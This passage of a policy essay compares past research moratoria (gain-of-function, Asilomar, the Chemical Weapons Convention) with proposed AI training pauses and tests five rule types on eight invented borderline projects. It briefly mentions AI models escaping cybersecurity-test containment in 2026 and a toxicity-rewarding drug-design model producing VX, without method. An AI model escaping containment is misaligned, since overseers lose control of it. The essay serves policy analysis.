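Even in biology, knowledge built up during the pause. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, told CIDRAP that his group had been identifying changes that help bird flu's copying machinery work in mammalian cells, using a system without live virus. When the pause ended, he planned to test how the changes affected virus replication. Unused AI methods could build up in the same way under a limit on large training runs.

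The government enforced its rules mainly by withholding money, which works when it pays for most of the research. Even in human pathogen research, the private sector does a quarter of the US work, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Private companies develop nearly all the leading AI models, so an AI pause would need a law that binds them directly.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

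In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. One type would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and the group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread.

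No authority enforced this moratorium, but researchers appear to have respected it. They did not have to register their plans, so there is no list of stopped projects like the one from 2014. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. They still wanted to defer a few types of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

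NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one (P4), with biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside. One disabled strain of *E. coli* could not grow without nutrients that the laboratory supplied. For experiments that put random pieces of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*, the rules included:

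| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1, with an ordinary laboratory strain |
| Mammals other than primates | P3, with a disabled strain |
| Primates, including humans | P4 with a disabled strain, or P3 with a more thoroughly tested one |
| Highly dangerous pathogens | Forbidden |

The race to make human insulin in bacteria exposed a problem with sorting research by type of experiment, because two teams trying to make the same protein faced very different rules. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to use a gene copied from human cells, and had to take its work to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre. The company Genentech and its academic partners built the gene from chemicals instead, which let them avoid the strictest containment, and they succeeded first.

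NIH began to loosen the guidelines that year, after further experiments suggested the early fears were exaggerated. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed only basic precautions. Local biosafety committees still review the rest. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must also apply the guidelines to its privately funded projects.

A rule about a technique also misses dangers that do not involve it. A natural virus can be far more dangerous than a harmless bacterium with one added gene, but only the bacterium falls under the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes "red tape for low-risk research". The new policy would add natural disease agents, toxins and prions, according to NIH's published comparison (2026).

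Graded containment resembles MIRI's division of training runs into free, monitored and banned levels. A list of approved AI methods would probably have the same weakness the guidelines had with insulin, since developers could look for an unrestricted way to get the same result.

A bigger difference is that the scientists at Asilomar wanted to contain only organisms, and they could publish everything they learned without releasing any. A partial pause also has to account for published papers. Containment makes more sense for a dangerous AI model than for a paper, because a company can keep the model on isolated computers, but the escapes from cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how easily this can fail.

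A model trained only on DNA is perhaps the closest AI equivalent of a disabled strain, because it has not learned to do anything else. A biologist could check a disabled strain by trying to grow it without its special nutrients. No test that simple would expose a general model sold as a narrow product, because the model may refuse other tasks that it can do.

The molecular biologists also had less money at stake. In 1974 hardly anyone sold products made with recombinant DNA, and Genentech did not yet exist. A laboratory that waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a rival, but it had no customers or investors.

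### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, uses both a purpose test and lists of chemicals. It treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

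The lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look. Each has its own limits, and these are typical examples:

| Schedule | Example and civilian use | When a site must declare production | When inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, almost none | Above 100 grams a year for research or medicine | Any declared site |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes |
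| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical can be illegal as a weapon without being on a list. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the convention's schedules did not mention Novichoks, but its purpose test already prohibited them as weapons. Member countries added them to Schedule 1 the following year. A rule that consisted only of a list would not have covered them until then.

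National governments apply the Chemical Weapons Convention through their own laws and declare relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which normally inspects about 240 industrial sites a year. The OPCW does not vet research proposals, so there is no count of stopped projects. Its clearest achievement is that member countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023.

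The purpose test has been hardest to enforce against governments. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules, because people need enormous amounts of it to treat water and make plastics. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another country, but none has ever done so.

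Exceptions for good purposes have also caused trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could argue that the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement covered this. The treaty's members did not formally decide until 2021 that the exception does not cover the use of aerosolised drugs that act on the brain.

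An AI rule on the same pattern would forbid research aimed at more capable general models and use compute thresholds to decide which projects to inspect. A large genome model would then prompt an inspection, rather than the ban it would face under a pure compute limit. The rule would also cover a small project that deliberately worked towards a prohibited model, though it could be enforced only if someone discovered the project.

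However, quantity is much better evidence of purpose in chemistry than in AI. A company with ten tonnes of sarin cannot plausibly claim to be doing medical research, but one with 10,000 AI chips may be training a protein model, a language model or both. A single copy of the finished weights is also enough to make a million more.

The software for a permitted purpose can be almost identical to the software for a forbidden one. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported changing a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. An inspector comparing the two versions would have found very little difference, but within six hours the altered one had generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The company did this as a warning and made none of the molecules.

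Commercial interests also helped the convention. Chemical companies could support it because nerve agents were not part of their civilian business, and they mainly wanted to protect trade secrets during inspections. By contrast, general models are the main product of several leading AI companies, and customers buy them for many of the purposes that a partial pause would permit.

### How moratoria end

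In the 2023 debate over an AI pause, an argument against a long one was that moratoria usually end in one of two ways: governments either lift them soon or turn them into indefinite bans. Recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause served as examples of the first, and nuclear testing and human cloning as examples of the second. The record of the biological cases is more mixed:

| Moratorium | Intended length | Actual length | What followed |
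|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference | 7 months | Graded rules, soon loosened |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | 60 days | About a year | Extra review |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Under a year | 38 months | Case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | More than 14 months | A funding ban, with review of doubtful projects |

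The first three fit the claim only if three years counts as "soon". All three also led to lasting oversight, which the claim leaves out. The fourth did become a ban. Bhattacharya (2026), the NIH director, calls it the first explicit prohibition of such work in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The ban covers much the same field as the pause lifted in 2017, so the end of a moratorium does not settle the matter for good. The Covid-19 pandemic and the argument over whether it began in a laboratory came between the two.

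The 2025 suspension also continued after the policy replacing it was issued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that flagged projects would stay on hold until the new review body was in place and agencies had issued guidance, which they had another 120 days to do.

Chemical weapons do not fit the claim neatly either. The United States stopped producing them in 1969 and started again in 1987, before the Chemical Weapons Convention banned them altogether. Nuclear testing, the claim's example, has a similar history. The 1958 moratorium collapsed in 1961, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

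A moratorium's conditions for ending probably matter more than whether it is called temporary. The 2014 pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials could do this without proving that the research was safe, but it still took them three years. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and officials can't bring about either just by adopting a policy.

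## Eight borderline projects under each rule

Rules about compute, methods and data, range of tasks, measured capability and purpose agree on the easy cases. Any of them would stop a new frontier chatbot and permit a new mammogram reader. They disagree about projects in between. The following eight are invented, but their sizes are realistic:

- A research institute trains a protein model with 100 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion amino-acid tokens, counting repeats, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Biologists will use it to predict how mutations change what a protein does.
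- Four university researchers develop a self-play algorithm that masters board games with a tenth of the practice that earlier methods needed. They test it only on small boards, using 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but their grant application mentions possible uses in other kinds of planning.
- A company that makes warehouse robots takes a general vision-language model, published before the pause, and trains it on robot recordings with another 2 × 10²² FLOP. It keeps some web images and captions in the mix so that the robot can still recognise unfamiliar objects.
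- A car maker trains a driving system from scratch with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training data consist entirely of camera footage from roads and records of how people drove.
- An AI company that also sells a general model trains a theorem prover on code and mathematics, and rewards it for proofs that a computer accepts. Training takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the company says that the prover is for mathematicians and for engineers who check software.
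- An engineer at a national weather service rewrites the attention calculation in its forecasting model so that it runs twice as fast on the same chips. The new routine gives the same output as the old one, and testing it takes 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- A start-up distills a general model with 4 billion parameters from a much larger existing one, so that people can use it on a phone without an internet connection. Training on 6 trillion tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
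- A software firm trains an AI tool to arrange the components of a chip so that signals have less far to travel. It uses 10²¹ FLOP and a collection of old chip layouts, and sells the tool to any chip designer.

### The verdicts

Suppose that the five rules take these forms:

- Compute: nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or post-train one with more than 10²³. These are the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, without its exemptions.
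- Method and data: nobody may train a model on general data such as web text or code, or develop a training technique, including faster code, that would work equally well for general models.
- Range of tasks: nobody may build a new system that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks.
- Measured capability: nobody may train a model that would score below 0.76 on OpenAI's log-perplexity test.
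- Purpose: nobody may do research that aims to make future general models more capable.

The last column of the table gives the verdict that seems best in light of what similar real projects have led to.

| Project | Compute | Method and data | Range | Capability | Purpose | Best judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Stop | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Self-play algorithm | Permit | Stop | Permit | Permit | Unclear | Stop |
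| Robot model | Permit | Stop | Stop | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Driving system | Stop | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Theorem prover | Permit | Stop | Permit | Permit | Permit | Stop, narrowly |
| Attention routine | Permit | Stop | Permit | Permit | Permit | Stop |
| Small general model | Permit | Stop | Stop | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Chip-design tool | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Stop for AI chips |

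The compute limit stops the protein model and the driving system because they use the most compute, although both are narrow. The other six projects pass, some by an enormous margin. Testing the attention routine, for example, takes a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

The rule on methods and data stops five projects. It stops the self-play algorithm and the attention routine because they would work as well in a general model as in a board game or a weather forecast. The other three, the robot model, the theorem prover and the small general model, are stopped because they learn from general data.

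The limit on range also stops the robot model, because it can still describe pictures and answer questions about them. It stops the small general model too, which is general by design and typical of its size. PPC Land reports that the European Commission's experts examined eight reference models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The algorithm and the attention routine pass because the rule limits what systems can do, and neither is a system.

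The capability limit permits all eight projects because none comes near the frontier. Pachocki designed his proposal for the strongest models. In an interview published on 7 December, he said, "We must establish a stopping point", as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A start-up that distilled a much better small model might come close to the limit, and could be tempted to use fewer, longer tokens so that its error per token looked worse. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models already use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so inspectors would have to correct for such differences anyway.

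Under the purpose rule, only the self-play algorithm is in doubt, because of one sentence in the grant application. An official who took that sentence seriously would stop the project, but would allow the same research if the application left the sentence out. The chip-design tool passes because its maker only wants to sell software, whatever its customers want to build.

### Which verdicts look wrong

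Protein models have contributed very little to general AI so far, and robot makers mostly borrow from general AI, so stopping either project would achieve little. The driving system probably contributes little too, but street footage shows much more of the world than amino-acid sequences do, so a version a hundred times larger would be worth reassessing. The small general model uses known methods and is weaker than the model it learned from.

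Developers of reasoning models, by contrast, would immediately want to know whether the self-play algorithm could reduce the number of attempts their models need in training, since they already let models attempt problems and reinforce what works. The algorithm might well fail on language, as tree search did for DeepSeek, but a regulator could not tell that from its results on board games.

The invented attention routine closely resembles a real one, FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford published in 2022. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory, and developers of language models quickly adopted it. If attention takes up 40% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by 20%, so the same chips do 25% more training per day. With the invented routine, sixteen H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years instead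 of five. A compute limit applies to operations rather than hours, so the routine would not make any permitted model larger. It would mainly make training cheaper and help anyone with a hidden cluster.

Better chip layouts help general AI in the same way, and Google has used one such tool, AlphaChip, to design the TPUs it trains its models on. None of the five rules would stop the chip-design tool, since it is small, narrow and trained on layouts. Scher and colleagues deal with this by separately restricting the design of more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre with such chips would use less electricity for the same performance and so be easier to hide.

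The theorem prover is the hardest project to classify. Training on checkable answers is already routine, so the method may add little, and it is unclear how much AlphaProof contributed to Gemini. But the prover could produce millions of checked proofs for the company to train its general model on. For a reader who thinks that data is unimportant, the rule on methods and data wrongly prohibits the prover, and the other rules correctly permit it.

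| Rule | Wrongly prohibited | Wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Protein model, driving system | Self-play algorithm, theorem prover, attention routine, chip-design tool |
| Method and data | Robot model, small general model | Chip-design tool |
| Range of tasks | Robot model, small general model | Self-play algorithm, theorem prover, attention routine, chip-design tool |
| Measured capability | None | Self-play algorithm, theorem prover, attention routine, chip-design tool |
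| Purpose | None | Theorem prover, attention routine, chip-design tool, perhaps the self-play algorithm |

These counts show whether each rule tends to allow too much or stop too much, but not how often it would err on ordinary projects, because all eight projects were chosen to be borderline. The limits on compute, range and capability apply to models, so they miss all four projects that help general AI by providing an algorithm, some proofs, faster code or better chips. Those misses matter less if the same limits later stop anyone from using the results in a large general model. The rule on methods and data catches three of the four, but it also stops a warehouse robot and a phone assistant.

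### Combining the rules

The exemptions in the draft by Scher and colleagues would probably allow the driving system to go ahead under supervision, because self-driving vehicles are among the listed examples. Protein models are not listed, so the institute would have to argue that a tool for predicting mutations is medical technology or is safe for some other reason.

A condition on data would work better than a list of fields. The rule could permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP if the data came entirely from one narrow source, such as proteins or road footage. The protein model and the driving system would both pass, and nobody would have to decide whether biology counts as medicine. A chatbot would still fail because it trains on general data, even if a car company trained it. Since nobody knows what a model might learn from an enormous amount of street footage, regulators would be wise to set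 a second, higher limit for these runs, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP.

This combination removes both of the compute limit's wrong prohibitions but none of its wrong permissions. An approved-methods list that applies above a compute floor is meant to reduce the wrong permissions. With the floor at 10²² FLOP, as in the draft, inspectors would read the code of the protein model, the robot model, the driving system, the theorem prover and the small general model. All five could probably proceed with methods already on the list. The self-play algorithm, the attention routine and the chip-design tool are the three projects most likely to produce something new, but inspectors would never see them because they fall below the floor.

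The list is still useful because it limits how the university team's algorithm can be used. The team could finish and publish it, but nobody could legally use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body approved it. The attention routine is harder to classify, because inspectors would have to decide whether code that gives the same output faster is a new method, and the draft does not clearly settle this.

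An approved-methods list alone would not be enough, because a company could train a frontier model with approved methods and more chips. The best combination for these eight projects is therefore a compute limit, an exception for large runs on narrow data, an approved-methods list above the floor, and a separate restriction on designing AI chips. It would permit the four projects that deserve it. The chip-design tool could be used for phones but not for AI chips. The self-play algorithm and the attention routine could spread only into small runs, at least while the pause lasted. The theorem prover would go ahead, and its proofs could end up in the training data of any general model the compute limit still allowed.

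Adding a capability limit would not change any of these verdicts today. It would be useful later if small models distilled with known methods became so capable that 10²⁴ FLOP was no longer a safe limit.

### Relabelling, splitting and moving

Companies and researchers would adapt to any of these rules, most easily by describing the same work differently. The university team could delete its sentence about planning, and a language-model developer could ask a weather service to publish a faster attention routine. The officials who grant exemptions would also face constant pressure to approve them, since each applicant has a useful product to show and hardly anyone lobbies for a refusal.

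Scher and colleagues' draft limits what a company can gain by relabelling a project, because it assumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A company caught with an illegal run therefore could not excuse it by calling it a protein model. The assumption does not apply to small projects, where a good description is enough.

Regulators could make relabelling harder by hiding how they detect forbidden work, but then honest users couldn't tell why their work had failed. Anthropic met this objection in June 2026, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" for covertly limiting Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. The company then reversed the policy, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). A government would have even more trouble defending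 a secret rule, because people need to know a law to obey it or appeal against it.

Splitting up a project to avoid a rule works best when the rule counts each part separately. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether a compute threshold should cover only pretraining or also post-training and the compute used to run a model. If it covered only pretraining, a developer could move more of the work to later stages.

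Under the draft's limits, the institute could in theory reach 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by training its protein model once with just under 10²⁴ and then post-training it eleven times with just under 10²³ each. However, each of these runs would need approval, and the inspectors would notice the repeated requests for the same model. To avoid inspectors, the institute would need more than 200 runs of under 10²² FLOP. Each would take 18 days on 16 H100s, so together they would take about ten years.

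Experiments are easier to split up than the training of a single large model, because a team can test an algorithm many times with different settings and keep each test small. To address this, the draft counts a large search over such settings as a training run. If the university researchers tried 30 versions of their algorithm at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, the total would be 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and they would need approval. But they could call the tests separate studies, and nobody would check because each one would be below the floor.

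A company can also divide the work between countries. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each of the three governments responsible for stopping its part of any prohibited research. Assigning responsibility is much harder when each part is harmless on its own, as when a university invents an algorithm, a weather service speeds up the code, and a third group combines them.

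The most important response to a long pause may be moving into an exempt field. If only protein and driving projects could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, engineers who wanted to work on very large models would move to those fields, and so would investors. Techniques have so far moved mostly from language models to protein models, but researchers could then test their ideas directly on language. During a pause, they would have a reason to develop general techniques on proteins and wait for the pause to end. The pause itself could therefore make an exemption less safe than past evidence suggests.

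Regulators could reduce this risk by applying the approved-methods list to exempt runs too. They could also ask what a project has done for its field. A protein team should be able to show laboratory results, and a driving team should be able to show fewer crashes. If a team has little to show except a lower prediction error and a faster way to train transformers, it is probably doing general research.

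### The default for unlisted work

No list of permitted or forbidden work can cover everything researchers will think of, so a law needs a default for unlisted work. It can either permit that work unless somebody bans it, or ban it unless somebody approves it.

American law has used both approaches. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even in a private company, unless a commission released it. In 1954 Congress had to loosen the system so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, by contrast, inventors may apply for patents on whatever they like, but an agency that sees a danger to national security can order them to keep an invention secret.

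If work is permitted unless banned, the regulator has to find dangerous projects and act before their results spread. The weather engineer could publish her routine the day she finished it, and a ban the following month would be pointless. A mistake then harms the public, who had no part in the decision. If work is banned unless approved, the harm falls mainly on researchers and people who would have benefited from their work. The engineer would have to wait even though her routine might improve storm warnings.

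Which default is better depends on how common and how harmful the dangerous projects are. Let p be the share of unlisted projects that advance general AI, and g the additional share of those that a regulator would catch by requiring approval. Let L be the average harm when such a project gets through, and D the average cost of review to a harmless project, including the ones refused by mistake. Requiring approval is better if

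p × g × L > (1 − p) × D

If 2% of projects advance general AI and half of those would be caught only if approval were required, the harm from a leak must be at least 98 times the burden of a review to justify requiring approval. If the share is 10%, a ratio of 18 is enough. People who fear extinction from general AI will readily accept either ratio, but most leaks would add only slightly to that risk, which lowers L considerably.

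The cost of waiting also varies widely relative to a project's size. At $2 per chip-hour, with H100s running at 40% of their top speed, the protein model takes about $2.8 million of computing, and the institute could probably plan for a two-month review. The robot maker's training costs only about $28,000. Two months of salaries for a small team would cost far more, so the review would be its main expense. A compute floor exempts the smallest projects, including the university team's, but above the floor the cost of waiting is still not proportional to a project's size.

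How quickly officials update their lists also matters. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a treaty proposal under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Yearly meetings may be enough for adjusting a threshold, but not for approving methods, because a robot maker that just missed one meeting would wait a year for the next.

Heavy penalties can turn a permissive default into a ban in practice. Suppose a law permits everything except general models, but leaves "general" vague and threatens offenders with prison, as the bill by Sanders and Casar does. A careful robot maker would ask for permission first, or drop the project. The EU has a milder form of this problem. The European Commission says its guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice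 can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A start-up can accept that uncertainty when it risks a fine, but probably not when its founders risk 20 years in prison. Regulators could help by giving binding answers within a fixed time.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also has an option between the two defaults, a presumption of approval, under which officials approve a request unless they find a reason not to. The technical body may give exempt projects between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP this presumption. The presumption also covers sales of AI chips between member countries, but not sales of the machines that make them. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

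The same reasoning suggests different defaults for the eight projects. Approval could be presumed for the driving system, the small general model, and the protein and robot models as long as their developers do not publish the weights, because a regulator that wrongly approved one could still order its developer to stop. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, so its use in large runs should need explicit approval, even if the research behind it does not. Researchers also need a way to report a result that turns out to be more general than they expected. The draft would require each country to provide a secure channel for this, but the weather engineer would have little reason to report her routine if she could then neither publish it nor use it in her own forecasts.
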